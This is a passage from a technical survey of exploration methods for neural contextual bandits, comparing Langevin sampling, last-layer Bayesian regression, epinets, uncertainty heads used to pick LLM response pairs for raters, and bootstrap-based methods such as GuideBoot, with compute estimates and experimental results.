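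Xu and colleagues run their steps just before each choice, and they used 100 steps per choice in the experiments. Since the steps use only past data, a system could also run them between decisions. For the advertising network, 100 steps on batches of 512 observations take about 6.5 billion multiply-adds, or 0.65 seconds at the speed assumed above. A visitor should not have to wait that long, but a background process could produce a new sample every 0.65 seconds, and the system could use it for everyone who arrives before the next one is ready. Xu and colleagues also gave the competing neural methods 100 gradient steps per round, so adding noise was the only extra work in each step in these tests.

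Each chain starts where the previous one stopped, so successive samples can be similar if too few steps separate them. Xu and colleagues prove a regret bound for linear models that matches the best known bound for linear Thompson sampling. In the worst case, their bound requires a number of steps proportional to the number of rounds $T$, although far fewer sufficed in their experiments. They have no such bound for neural networks, and they cite a 2019 result that errors in posterior sampling can make Thompson sampling's regret grow in proportion to $T$.

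Thompson sampling needs only the latest sample, so it holds $p$ weights and takes $K$ passes, like a greedy policy. A UCB policy would have to store $S$ samples and run every candidate through each one. Storing 30 samples takes five megabytes for the advertising network and more than a terabyte for a nine-billion-weight model.

Storing several samples can also help Thompson sampling, because the system can pick a different one for each visitor. Wang and Zhou tested an earlier method that trains several sets of weights together and picks one at random for each decision. A whole run took 62 to 750 seconds, depending on the dataset, compared with 12 to 15 seconds for Bayes by Backprop. Most of the difference must come from training, since both methods use one set of weights per decision.

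### The 2018 comparison

Riquelme and colleagues were the first to test broadly whether these approximations lead to good decisions. They turned eight datasets into bandit problems, added the wheel bandit, and ran each method 50 times. Every neural method used the same network, with two hidden layers of 100 units and one output per action, so a single pass scored all the actions. Most methods had three versions, one with settings chosen in advance and two tuned on different datasets.

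For each method, the table shows the version with the best average rank. Regret is expressed as a percentage of a random policy's regret. In the wheel problem shown, the high reward is available in about 10 percent of contexts. Stochastic gradient Fisher scoring is a Markov chain method that, like Langevin Monte Carlo, adds noise to gradient steps.

| Method | Average rank | Mushroom | Shuttle | Forest cover | Wheel |
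|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model, exact posterior | 13.9 | 2.4 | 7.3 | 34.0 | 10.7 |
| Dropout | 20.3 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 29.3 | 63.1 |
| Stochastic gradient Fisher scoring | 21.8 | 3.8 | 1.4 | 30.1 | 62.3 |
| Epsilon-greedy network | 23.2 | 3.1 | 1.1 | 28.1 | 67.1 |
| Greedy network | 28.7 | 6.7 | 2.9 | 27.7 | 104.7 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 34.4 | 4.1 | 1.9 | 38.5 | 89.3 |

Bayes by Backprop ranked below a greedy network, even though it tracks uncertainty in every weight. To find out why, Riquelme and colleagues applied it to a linear model, where the best mean-field approximation has a formula. Longer training brought Bayes by Backprop closer to that solution but never reached it, and training time had a far larger effect than the gap between the mean-field solution and the exact posterior. The main problem was therefore incomplete training, at least in the linear case. In supervised learning,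 one can train until the approximation settles, but a bandit system keeps receiving new data, and Riquelme and colleagues thought full optimisation after every update required too much computation.

Poor estimates also affect which data the system collects. If the system settles on one mediocre action, its approximate posterior will eventually be accurate for that action and stay close to the prior for the others. The exact posterior given the same data would be similar, so comparing the two would not reveal the problem.

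Dropout did much better than Bayes by Backprop while using far fewer random numbers. But Riquelme and colleagues did not test a network that used dropout only during training, so they could not tell whether dropout improved exploration or just the fit. The results depended heavily on the settings. With its original settings, dropout had a regret of 108.2 percent on the wheel, worse than choosing at random. Tuning on the mushroom data lowered dropout's regret but raised the Markov chain method's from 25.6 percent to 62.3 percent. A method that keeps uncertainty only in the last layer had a regret of 11.4 percent without tuning.

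### The 2025 comparison

Xu and colleagues reported better results for Markov chains. Their Langevin method had lower regret than every other neural method on the shuttle, mushroom, forest cover and telescope data sets. On CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs, it clearly beat all of them except a UCB method that explores only through the last layer. That method learned almost as fast but had higher regret in the long run.

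Anand and Liaw (2025), in *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits*, used the same training procedure and got less favourable results. They mainly tested a "feel-good" bonus, which gives extra probability to models that predict high rewards. In theory, it improves the regret bound for linear models from $d^{3/2}\sqrt{T}$ to $d\sqrt{T}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. The bonus changes only the distribution that the chain samples from, so a decision still takes one pass per candidate. The table gives the average total regret over five runs of 10,000 to 15,000 rounds. The version of NeuralUCB in the table uses only the last hidden layer for its exploration bonus.

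| Dataset | Langevin | Langevin with bonus | Epsilon-greedy | NeuralUCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 2,457 | 3,505 | 2,658 | 2,444 |
| Forest cover | 7,594 | 7,568 | 4,629 | 4,798 |
| Telescope | 2,220 | 2,198 | 2,005 | 2,112 |
| Mushroom | 351 | 435 | 154 | 214 |
| Shuttle | 210 | 214 | 372 | 2,981 |
| MNIST | 1,706 | 2,882 | 1,905 | 1,719 |

Epsilon-greedy had the lowest regret on three datasets, Langevin sampling on two and NeuralUCB on one. On the forest cover data, Langevin sampling had 64 percent more regret than epsilon-greedy, whereas Xu and colleagues had found Langevin sampling better. Some of the other differences are small compared with the variation between runs, which on MNIST had a standard deviation of 554 for Langevin sampling. Anand and Liaw warn that the samplers are sensitive to their settings, which they tuned with only a modest search. This could explain part of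 the disagreement with Xu and colleagues. They also suggest that the randomness of ordinary training may already provide enough exploration on these datasets.

Their simulations with linear models compared samplers of different accuracy. With 20 weights, plain Langevin sampling had a regret of 63 and MALA had 61. With 40 weights, they had 129 and 101, so MALA's correction helped more in the larger problem. Another version of Langevin sampling needs less computation because it estimates the gradient from small batches of data, and it adjusts the estimate using a correction computed at an earlier setting of the weights. Its regret was 73 with 20 weights but 19,237 with 40, where Anand and Liaw believe the gradient correction became out of date. Sampling from the exact posterior did not guarantee the lowest regret. Standard linear Thompson sampling, which does this, had a regret of 115 with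 20 weights and 205 with 40, higher than plain Langevin sampling and MALA in both cases, although the widths of the distributions also differed between methods.

Anand and Liaw left MALA and other more elaborate samplers out of the neural tests because these samplers needed too much computation. Their comparison therefore doesn't show whether more accurate samples would have helped the networks. Any extra sampling would have taken place before the decision, which would still have needed only one forward pass per candidate.

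## Keeping the uncertainty in the last layer or in small added heads

A UCB policy that samples all of a network's weights needs $S$ forward passes per candidate. Nearly all of that computation happens in the trunk, the large part of the network that turns raw inputs into features. If only the small head on top of the trunk is treated as uncertain, the system can run the trunk once per candidate and compute the uncertainty from its output. The extra computation is then modest even for a UCB policy, and with a very large trunk it is a tiny share of the total. The drawback is that the system ignores uncertainty in the trunk's features, which were learned from limited data.

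### Bayesian regression on learned features

Let $\phi(x)$ be the $h$ outputs of the last hidden layer for the input $x$. Most reward models end with a linear layer, so the prediction is $\phi(x)^\top\theta$, where $\theta$ holds the last layer's weights. If we hold the earlier layers fixed, this is a linear model, so all the formulas for linear models apply with $\phi(x)$ in place of $x$.

NeuralLinear, one of the methods that Riquelme and colleagues compared in 2018, uses this fact for Thompson sampling. It trains a network in the usual way, ignores the trained output layer and fits a Bayesian linear regression from $\phi(x)$ to the rewards. If all actions share one set of last-layer weights, the policy is

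$$\theta' \sim N(m, A^{-1}), \qquad a_t = \arg\max_a \phi(x_{t,a})^\top\theta'.$$

Xu, Wen and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Contextual Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration*, introduced the UCB version, Neural-LinUCB:

$$a_t = \arg\max_a \Big[\phi(x_{t,a})^\top m + \alpha\sqrt{\phi(x_{t,a})^\top A^{-1}\phi(x_{t,a})}\,\Big].$$

In both, $A$ is an $h \times h$ matrix that sums $\phi\phi^\top$ over past choices, so computing a bonus takes on the order of $h^2$ operations, compared with $p^2$ for NeuralUCB's full matrix. The advertising network has 128 units in its last hidden layer, so the matrix has 16,384 entries instead of 1.8 billion.

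The table compares policies for that network and a request with 450 candidates.

| Policy | Multiply-adds | Relative to greedy |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 19 million | 1 |
| Thompson sampling, last layer drawn in advance | 19 million | 1 |
| UCB from 30 draws of the last layer | 21 million | 1.1 |
| Neural-LinUCB | 26 million | 1.4 |
| UCB from 30 draws of all the weights | 570 million | 30 |

Thirty draws of the last layer take less arithmetic than the exact bonus, because each draw needs only 128 multiply-adds per candidate, but they give a rougher bound. With either method, a UCB policy needs less than 50% more arithmetic than the greedy policy, so Pan and colleagues' claim that deciding with a posterior is slow does not hold here.

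The regression also has an exact posterior at every stage of the trunk's training. Riquelme and colleagues think this explains why NeuralLinear was robust and easy to tune. Methods such as Bayes by Backprop learn the features and the uncertainty together, and a bandit system has to act before either has converged.

### Timings on MNIST

In *Variance-Aware Linear UCB with Deep Representation for Neural Contextual Bandits*, Bui, Mallada and Liu (2025) timed action selection and network updates separately over 100 rounds of the MNIST problem on a single graphics card.

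| Method | Choosing actions (s) | Updating the network (s) |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralUCB | 6.42 | 2.28 |
| Neural Thompson Sampling | 7.27 | 2.62 |
| Neural-LinUCB | 0.43 | 1.86 |
| Variance-aware Neural-LinUCB | 0.43 | 1.86 |

The last-layer methods took about 4 milliseconds per decision, while NeuralUCB took 64 and Neural Thompson Sampling 73. Network update times differed much less, so nearly all of the time saved is in making decisions. NeuralUCB's full matrix would not fit in the card's 24 gigabytes of memory, so the slower methods must have used an approximation such as the diagonal.

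A decision with the diagonal approximation takes about five times as much arithmetic as a greedy one, which alone would predict a smaller gap. The rest of the gap probably comes from the software, because a last-layer method can send all ten candidates through the trunk in one batch, while a gradient method usually runs a separate backward pass for each.

Xu and colleagues timed whole runs of 15,000 rounds, including training, against the diagonal version of NeuralUCB. Neural-LinUCB took 783 seconds on the shuttle data and NeuralUCB took 19,028, but on the telescope data they took 7,263 and 18,579. Training time can thus hide much of the difference in decision time. Neural-LinUCB also had lower regret on all three datasets they tried. Xu and colleagues suggest that the diagonal approximation made NeuralUCB's exploration inaccurate. If so, ignoring uncertainty in the trunk did less harm than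 ignoring the correlations between weights.

The variance-aware method in the table changes only how the system updates $A$ and $m$. It gives an observation more weight when its reward can vary less. A reward between 0 and 1 with predicted mean $\mu$ has a variance of at most $\mu(1-\mu)$, which is 0.25 at a predicted click rate of one half and 0.09 at a rate of one tenth. On a synthetic problem with 10,000 rounds, the weighting reduced total regret by about 600, to below 1,000, and added no measurable time to a decision.

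### When the trunk is wrong

A last-layer method cannot represent uncertainty about anything the trunk leaves out. Suppose a system has shown an ad 10,000 times, always in the daytime, and the trunk has learned to ignore the hour. A visit at night then produces the same features as a visit by day, so the method assigns both the same tiny variance, although the system has no data about the ad at night. NeuralUCB could distinguish the two visits, because the weights attached to the hour would still affect its gradient.

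The regret bound for Neural-LinUCB has two terms, and the second accounts for this kind of error. The first grows as $\sqrt{T}$, as for a linear model. The second is proportional to $T$ times a measure of the gap between the network's predictions and the true rewards, divided by the sixth root of the trunk's width. Keeping the second term down to $\sqrt{T}$ requires a width of at least $T^3$, even if the gap stays bounded. For the 15,000 rounds that Xu and colleagues ran, that would be about $3.4 \times 10^{12}$ units per layer, and they used 2,000. The evidence for the practical method is therefore experimental, as with NeuralUCB.

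In one of Bui and colleagues' synthetic tests, Neural-LinUCB's confidence intervals were much too narrow, about a fifth as wide as NeuralUCB's. Its calibration error, which measures how far stated confidence levels are from actual frequencies, was 0.90, against 0.26 for NeuralUCB and 0.15 for the variance-aware method. It still collected slightly more reward than NeuralUCB, 10,929 against 10,658. Poor calibration does not always lead to poor choices, because the choice depends only on how the candidates are ranked.

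### When the trunk changes

A second problem is that the matrix $A$ records which directions in feature space the data have covered, but retraining the trunk changes what those directions mean.

For example, suppose a trunk has two outputs, and the system has shown ad A, whose features are $(1, 0)$, ten times. If the matrix $A$ started as the identity, its diagonal entries are now 11 and 1. Retraining then changes ad A's features to $(0, 1)$ and gives $(1, 0)$ to ad B, which the system has never shown.

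| Ad | Times shown | Variance from the old matrix | Variance after recomputing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| B | 0 | 0.09 | 1.00 |

With the old matrix, the system would explore the ad it has more data on and neglect the other. This can happen even if the predictions haven't changed. For example, swapping two hidden units leaves a network's function the same but makes the stored matrix wrong.

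Riquelme and colleagues avoided the problem by running all the past data through the new trunk after every update and refitting the regression. They warn that this may take too much computation in practice. For the advertising network, a million observations would take about 42 billion multiply-adds for the forward passes and another 16 billion to rebuild the matrix. At ten billion a second, that is about six seconds, which is easy to run in the background. For a language model with nine billion weights, recomputing the features of 200,000 pairs of 500-token responses would take about $1.8 \times 10^{18}$ multiply-adds, a large fraction of the computation needed to train on them.

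Neural-LinUCB computes the features for each choice with the current trunk, adds them to its matrix, and does not recompute them after retraining. Xu and colleagues start every retraining from the same random weights, which should keep the features similar from one retraining to the next but cannot guarantee it.

Recomputing also requires the system to store every observation. If storage is limited, the system loses what it learned about exploration with the old features. Zahavy and Mannor (2019) call this catastrophic forgetting in *Neural Linear Bandits*, and they propose a correction, likelihood matching, that carries the information over to the new features. A later version by Nabati, Zahavy and Mannor (2021), in *Online Limited Memory Neural-Linear Bandits with Likelihood Matching*, works fully online and performed about as well as a system with unlimited storage on a variety of datasets.

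### LinUCB on a language model's features

Freezing the trunk removes the problem of changing features. *OLIVIA* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this for language-model agents that solve tasks by calling software tools. At each step the agent writes some reasoning and then picks a tool. An ordinary agent picks the tool with its language model, which does not learn from the outcome. OLIVIA instead uses the model's last hidden state just before the choice as the feature vector for LinUCB, with separate weights and a separate matrix for each tool. The reward is 1 if the task still needs the chosen tool and 0 otherwise.

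The weights for each tool start from the language model's representation of the tool's name, so the first choices are not random. After each choice, the system updates one inverse matrix with the Sherman–Morrison formula. The language model never changes.

Yu and colleagues tested OLIVIA with two language models, of about four and seven billion weights, on four sets of tasks. They scored the chosen tools with F1, which combines the share of chosen tools that were right and the share of right tools that the agent chose. OLIVIA raised the smaller model's score from 0.520 to 0.585 on one set and from 0.272 to 0.366 on another. Across the eight combinations of model and task set, it beat the unmodified agent every time and a method that keeps written notes on past tasks seven times. The unmodified agent did not learn at all, and the note-taking method updated its notes only after each task, so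 the comparison shows the value of learning from each step but not how much the exploration bonus contributed.

The decision layer needs little computation. With a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, computing a bonus takes about 17 million multiply-adds per tool. For 20 tools that is 340 million, about a twentieth of what a seven-billion-weight model needs to generate one token (a word or word fragment). Memory is a tighter limit. Each tool's matrix would take up 67 megabytes at four bytes per number, so 1,000 tools would need 67 gigabytes, more than twice as much as the language model. Sharing a single matrix across all tools would avoid this, but the features would then have to describe the tool as well as the task.

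### Epistemic neural networks and the epinet

A system can also put something other than linear regression on top of a trunk. An epistemic neural network takes an extra random input $z$, called the epistemic index, and its predictions vary with $z$ to the extent that the system is uncertain. Each value of $z$ stands for one plausible reward model. Ensembles fit this definition, with $z$ selecting the member, and so does Monte Carlo dropout, with $z$ as the dropout mask.

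An epinet is a small head that makes an existing network epistemic. Zhu and Van Roy applied it to recommendation in *Scalable Neural Contextual Bandit for Recommender Systems*. With $\hat f(x)$ as the ordinary prediction, the full output is

$$f(x, z) = \hat f(x) + \big(g(\phi(x), z) + g_0(\phi(x), z)\big)^\top z.$$

Both $g$ and $g_0$ are small networks that start from random weights. Training changes $g$ but not $g_0$, which serves as a prior. For each observation, the system draws several values of $z$ and adjusts the weights so that the prediction fits the reward for every value drawn. It also blocks the epinet's training signal from reaching the trunk.

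Suppose $z$ is a single number from a standard Gaussian, and $g_0$ gives 0.3 for two ads. If the first ad has plenty of data, training pushes $g$ towards $-0.3$, which cancels $g_0$, and the prediction no longer depends on $z$. If the second is unlike anything in the data, $g$ may still be near zero, and the prediction is then $\hat f(x) + 0.3z$, with a standard deviation of 0.3. In practice $g$ generalises between similar ads, so the uncertainty also falls for ads that resemble those the system has shown.

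To choose an action by Thompson sampling, the system draws one $z$, uses it for all candidates and picks the candidate with the highest output. Sharing $z$ preserves the correlations between candidates. Unlike Bayesian linear regression, the epinet has no $h \times h$ matrix and no exact posterior. How well the spread of its outputs matches the true uncertainty depends on the size of $g_0$ and on training.

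### Results in recommender systems

Zhu and Van Roy tested the epinet on logs from a Microsoft news service. At each step the system chose among the articles the service had shown a user, so the logs contained the outcome of every possible choice. The first five rows below use the same basic network, with hidden layers of 1,000, 500, 100 and 50 units. The last row is Epistemic Neural Recommendation (ENR), their own design.

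| Method | Time per decision (ms) | Training time (s) | Click-through rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy | 0.6 | 0.11 | 17.1% |
| Neural-LinUCB | 4.5 | 0.13 | 18.9% |
| NeuralUCB, last layer only | 9.8 | 0.13 | 18.8% |
| Ensemble | 0.6 | 0.72 | 19.3% |
| Epinet | 0.7 | 0.12 | 20.4% |
| ENR | 0.95 | 0.18 | 22.8% |

The epinet got the most clicks of the five methods that used the basic network, and it took little more time than epsilon-greedy to decide or train. It added about 10,000 weights to a network of 760,000. The ensemble decided as quickly as the epinet because it ran one member per decision, but it took six times as long to train.

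Neural-LinUCB was surprisingly slow. With 50 units in the last hidden layer, its bonus takes about 2,550 multiply-adds, a third of one percent of a forward pass, yet each decision took more than seven times as long as with epsilon-greedy. NeuralUCB restricted to the last layer took twice as long as Neural-LinUCB. On a second dataset, with 3,327 items to choose from at every step, last-layer NeuralUCB needed 1.6 seconds per decision, compared with 0.036 for Neural-LinUCB and 0.012 for ENR. For a linear output layer, the gradient with respect to the last layer's weights is $\phi(x)$, so the two UCB methods compute essentially the same bonus. The difference in their times must therefore come mostly from the implementation. A careless implementation can make a last-layer method slow, so these timings don't show that the method has to be.

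ENR multiplies the user's features by the article's and attaches its uncertainty heads to the combined features rather than to the last hidden layer. Zhu and Van Roy argue that the later layers discard information that the uncertainty estimate needs, as in the example of the ad at night. To reach a click-through rate of 20 percent, ENR needed 62,000 interactions, while the best ordinary network with an epinet needed 145,000 and the best ensemble 142,000. By this measure the epinet alone was no better than an ensemble, though it took less compute to train, and the large reduction in interactions came from the combined features.

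### Choosing responses for raters

With language models, the trunk is so large that the size of the heads hardly affects the total computation. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) built a reward model by adding ten heads to the frozen trunk of Gemini Nano, a small Google language model. Each head had two hidden layers of 128 units. For each prompt, the system generated 100 candidate responses and chose two to send to a rater.

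Double Thompson sampling was the most successful rule. It picks a random head and takes the response that head scores highest, then does the same with another head, repeating the second draw until the two responses differ. This rule needed about a tenth as many pairs to match the performance reached with 30,000 randomly chosen pairs. It also did much better than the best rule without uncertainty, which favoured responses with high predicted rewards.

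A different rule, called infomax, chose the pair whose outcome the heads disagreed about most. It learned quickly at first but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling, perhaps because it kept selecting responses already known to be poor. The heads predicted one choice about as well as a single reward model did, but they were much better at predicting two choices jointly. Wen and colleagues' coin example shows why joint prediction is the right test.

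All the rules eventually stopped improving. Dwaracherla and colleagues attribute this to the reward model's limited capacity and expect that training the trunk as well would help.

Asghari and colleagues trained the trunk of their reward model, which starts from a Gemma language model with about nine billion weights. One head with two hidden layers of 1,024 units gives the ordinary estimate, and 100 pairs of heads represent uncertainty. Each pair has a fixed random prior head with layers of 256 units and a trained head with layers of 1,024. The epistemic index $Z$ runs from 0 to 100. When $Z$ is 0, the model returns the ordinary estimate. Otherwise, it adds the outputs of pair $Z$ to that estimate.

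The system works through prompts in batches of 64:

1. The current chatbot model writes 16 responses to each prompt.
2. The trunk processes each response once, and all the heads score the result.
3. For each of the 120 possible pairs of responses, the system computes the probability that a rater prefers the first, once for each $Z$ from 1 to 100:

$$P(Y \succ Y' \mid Z) = \frac{e^{r(Y, Z)}}{e^{r(Y, Z)} + e^{r(Y', Z)}}.$$

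4. It sends the pair for which this probability varies most across $Z$ to a rater.
5. It uses the choices to update the trunk together with the ordinary head. It then updates the 100 trained heads with the trunk frozen, and finally the chatbot model.

The variance in the fourth step measures only epistemic uncertainty. It is zero if every head gives a probability of 0.5. If half the heads give 0.9 and the other half give 0.1, the average is still 0.5 but the variance is 0.16. For a prompt that asked whether a comment was positive or negative, the pair of responses with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral."

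This rule is close to infomax, which performed worse than double Thompson sampling in the 2024 experiments. Its weakness may matter less here because the chatbot model that generates the 16 responses improves throughout, so fewer of them are poor.

The system's tenfold saving means that fewer than 20,000 choices achieved the same win rate as 200,000. The win rate is how often a rater prefers the trained model's responses to the original Gemma model's. A simulated rater, a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, both made the choices and judged the final results. Real raters could be inconsistent in ways that such a simulator does not reproduce.

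To separate the effect of uncertainty from the effect of frequent updates, Asghari and colleagues also tested a version that updated its models after every batch but picked two of the 16 responses at random for rating. That version did much better than offline training, and using uncertainty to choose the pairs improved performance further. Both versions needed a small positive adjustment to the chatbot's training signal. Without it, performance collapsed partway through training.

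The paper also projects a thousandfold gain, with one million choices matching a billion under offline training. No experiment came near that scale. The projection comes from fitting a curve to each method's win rate and extending it. The offline curve is extended from 200,000 choices to a billion, about 5,000 times as many.

### The heads' computation against the trunk's

A language model uses nearly every weight once for each token it processes. A trunk with nine billion weights therefore needs about 4.5 trillion multiply-adds to read a 500-token response, not counting the prompt. The heads run only once per response, on the trunk's final output. Asghari and colleagues put their extra weights at well under 5 percent of the total, so 450 million multiply-adds is a generous estimate for the heads. At that estimate, the heads do about one part in 10,000 of the arithmetic.

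The table compares the work of scoring 16 responses. An ensemble of 100 separate reward models would also provide 100 opinions about each response.

| Design | Multiply-adds | Weights in memory |
|---|---|---|
| One model, no uncertainty | 72 trillion | 9 billion |
| One trunk with 100 pairs of heads | 72 trillion, plus 7 billion for the heads | Up to 9.5 billion |
| 100 separate models | 7,200 trillion | 900 billion |

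On hardware that completes 100 trillion multiply-adds a second, the first two designs would take about 0.7 seconds and the third 72 seconds. At four bytes per weight, the separate models would fill 3.6 terabytes. Training the heads also takes little compute, because updating them does not require backpropagation through the trunk.

The difference in compute between UCB and Thompson sampling, which is large when all the weights are random, also nearly disappears. For each response, double Thompson sampling uses a few heads and the variance rule uses all 100, but both run the trunk only once.

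The separate models would add disagreement about the features themselves. The 100 pairs of heads all read the same output, so if the trunk represents a correct and a subtly wrong answer in the same way, every head scores the two equally and the system doesn't ask about them. Asghari and colleagues list modelling uncertainty deeper in the network as future work.

Most of the extra computation in this system comes from the number of candidates. Usually, a system generates two responses per prompt and sends both to a rater, which takes about 9 trillion multiply-adds for 500-token responses. Generating 16 responses takes 72 trillion, and scoring them takes another 72 trillion. The total is 16 times the usual amount, and the heads account for less than 0.01% of it. A company can justify the extra computation if ratings are scarcer than computation, and raters don't have to wait because the system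 can prepare each batch of pairs in advance.

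## Training several models on resampled and altered data

Separately trained networks can learn different features, unlike heads on a shared trunk. Pan and colleagues' GuideBoot keeps $M$ such networks and uses one at random for each decision, so decisions stay as fast as greedy ones while training and storage grow $M$-fold. This explores well only if the networks disagree where data are scarce, which several methods try to ensure by changing the data each network learns from.

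### The bootstrap in place of a posterior

The bootstrap measures uncertainty without a posterior. It draws $n$ times at random with replacement from $n$ observations, so some observations appear several times and others not at all, and fits the model to that sample. Repeating this gives a collection of fitted models whose spread shows how much the fit depends on which data were observed. *Bootstrapped Thompson Sampling and Deep Exploration* (Osband and Van Roy, 2015) replaces the posterior draw in Thompson sampling with one such model. Each fit takes only ordinary training, so the method works for deep networks.

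Fitting a new bootstrap model for every decision would mean retraining on all the data while a visitor waits. Osband and Van Roy therefore suggest keeping $M$ models, updating them in parallel and picking one at random for each decision. *Thompson sampling with the online bootstrap* (2014) resamples a stream of data by having each model randomly count each new observation either twice or not at all, so the system never has to go back to old records.

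The advertising network has 42,000 weights in its layers and uses about 130,000 more numbers to represent the 16,200 feature values in the data from one Tencent site. Five copies take up only 3.4 megabytes, whereas five copies of a reward model with nine billion weights would take up 180 gigabytes. Osband and Van Roy point out that networks could share their lower layers to save computation, which would again give a trunk with several heads.

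### Two ads with 50 impressions each

Resampling can only reuse outcomes that have already been observed. Pan and colleagues illustrate the problem with two ads, A and B, whose true click rates are 2 and 3 percent. The system has shown each ad 50 times. Ad A has one click and ad B has none. Every resample of ad B's record contains 50 impressions and no clicks, so its estimated click rate is always zero. They conclude that the system would always show ad A, although ad B is better.

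The system can still show ad B when the two ads' estimates tie. A resample of ad A's record leaves out its single click with probability $(49/50)^{50}$, or 36 percent, and both estimates are then zero. If the system breaks ties at random, it shows ad B 18 percent of the time. If it breaks ties in favour of ad A, it never shows ad B. Ties become rare as ad A collects clicks. Once ad A has ten clicks from 500 impressions, the probability of a tie is about 1 in 24,000, so the system almost never shows ad B unless someone has clicked on it by then. Neural networks rarely produce exact ties, and which of two such ads they rated higher would depend on their starting weights and on what they had learned from similar ads.

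Bad luck of this kind is common when click rates are low. An ad with a click rate of 3 percent gets no clicks in 50 impressions 22 percent of the time. Kveton, Szepesvári and colleagues (2018), in *Garbage In, Reward Out*, derive a lower bound on the resulting regret. Suppose the system tries each of two actions $k$ times and then relies on resampling, with a tie-breaking rule chosen at random in advance. If the better action has success rate $\mu$ and the other is worse by $\Delta$, then

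$$R(T) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\mu)^k\,\Delta\,(T-k).$$

For these two ads and $k = 50$, the average loss is at least 1,090 clicks per million impressions and grows in proportion to $T$.

Thompson sampling avoids the trap because its prior allows for outcomes that have not occurred yet. With the same uniform prior as in the earlier ad example, Beta(1, 1), the posteriors are Beta(2, 50) for ad A and Beta(1, 51) for ad B. The probability that ad B gets the higher draw is

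$$\frac{50 \times 51}{101 \times 102} \approx 0.25.$$

### GuideBoot's fake samples

GuideBoot builds a prior into the data. Each of its $M$ networks repeats the following steps.

1. Draw a batch of records at random, with replacement, from the stored history.
2. For each record in the batch, with features $x$, add a fake record with the same features and reward 1 with probability $g(x)$. Independently, add one with reward 0, also with probability $g(x)$.
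3. Take a gradient step on the combined batch and discard the fake records.

In the simplest version, $g(x) = \alpha/n$, capped at 1, where $n is the number of times the system has shown the ad and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the prior. With $\alpha = 1$, an ad shown 50 times contributes about 50 records to a full resample, and each adds a fake click with probability 1/50, which makes about one fake click in total. An ad shown 5,000 times also gets about one, but this hardly changes its estimate, whereas one fake click in 50 impressions changes an estimate considerably.

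The table shows how often each policy would choose ad B if it made a new estimate for every decision.

| Policy | Share of decisions for ad B |
|---|---|
| Greedy | 0% |
| Resampling, ties go to ad A | 0% |
| Resampling, ties broken at random | 18% |
| Thompson sampling, Beta(1, 1) prior | 25% |
| GuideBoot, $\alpha = 1$, ties broken at random | 26% |

Pan and colleagues explain the agreement by comparing means and variances. With $s$ clicks from $n$ impressions and a Beta($\alpha$, $\alpha$) prior, the posterior has mean $(\alpha+s)/(2\alpha+n)$. Adding one fake click and one fake non-click, each with weight $\alpha$, before resampling gives an estimate with the same mean. The variances are nearly equal:

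$$\text{Beta: } \frac{(\alpha+s)(\alpha+n-s)}{(2\alpha+n)^2(2\alpha+n+1)}, \qquad \text{GuideBoot: } \frac{(\alpha+s)(\alpha+n-s)}{(2\alpha+n)^3}.$$

With $\alpha = 1$, GuideBoot's variance is a third too large after one impression and 2 percent too large after 50. The algorithm itself adds the fake records after resampling, which gives almost the same distribution and keeps them out of the stored history.

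When many ads share a network, Pan and colleagues replace $n$ with a measure of how much data the system has on similar inputs. One option is still the number of impressions of the ad. Another combines the counts of all the categories that describe the input, by adding up their reciprocals and taking the reciprocal of the sum, so the smallest count has the most effect. If the system has shown an ad 10 times, and has 1,000 impressions in the visitor's city and 100,000 on the visitor's type of device, the result is 9.9.

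These counts don't detect unfamiliar combinations of familiar features. An ad with 10,000 daytime impressions and none at night has a high count, and so do the night hours, because other ads ran then. GuideBoot therefore adds almost no fake records for that ad and is little more likely to explore it at night than a last-layer method that ignores the hour. Pan and colleagues allow more sophisticated uncertainty measures in place of counts, but their experiments use only counts.

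### Exact weights and thin tails

Osband and Van Roy had already found a way to match the beta posterior exactly. Their method adds artificial clicks and non-clicks to the data, then gives each observation, real or artificial, a random weight from an exponential distribution with mean 1 instead of a whole number of copies. If the numbers of artificial clicks and non-clicks equal the two parameters of the beta prior, the weighted click rate is a draw from the posterior. The artificial data give the method an informative prior, although Pan and colleagues describe it as relying on a degenerate one.

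The difference matters because two distributions can have the same mean and variance but very different tails. Suppose an action succeeds half the time, and the alternative is known to succeed a quarter of the time. If the action fails in its first 38 trials, Thompson sampling with a Beta(1, 1) prior has a 1 in 75,000 chance of trying it again. Resampling with one artificial success and one artificial failure added to the data has a 1 in 25 million chance.

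Vaswani, Kveton and colleagues (2018), in *New Insights into Bootstrapping for Bandits*, prove that this thin tail makes regret grow almost in proportion to $T$, and that the same happens with any fixed number of artificial observations. Their bound applies only when $T$ exceeds $e^{10^{35}}$, so it has little direct practical force. GuideBoot has no regret bound, and it probably shares the weakness because its number of fake clicks has a similarly thin tail. Exponential weights would avoid the weakness for ads with separate click rates, and weighting a record in training takes no more work than copying it.

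Kveton and colleagues solve the problem with Giro, a method that adds $a$ artificial successes and $a$ artificial failures for every real observation, so the artificial data remain a fixed share of the total. The estimate for an action with success rate $\mu$ converges to $(\mu+a)/(2a+1)$, which preserves the ranking of the actions. They prove that regret grows only with the logarithm of $T$ when rewards are 0 or 1 and there is no context.

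The method suits advertising less well. With $a = 0.5$, click rates of 2 and 3 percent become 26 and 26.5 percent, which halves the gap between the ads, and the artificial clicks add far more noise than the real ones. Pan and colleagues found that large values of $a$ gave unacceptable results in their advertising tests and settled on 0.01, whereas Kveton and colleagues' informal argument that Giro explores enough requires $a$ to be about a third.

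### Learning from a stream

A large advertising system may be unable to store or resample its whole history. In the streaming version of GuideBoot, the system collects recent records, such as those from the last ten seconds, in a buffer. For each network, it shuffles the buffer, splits it into small batches, adds a separate set of fake records and trains the network on each batch once. The system then sends the updated networks to the servers and empties the buffer.

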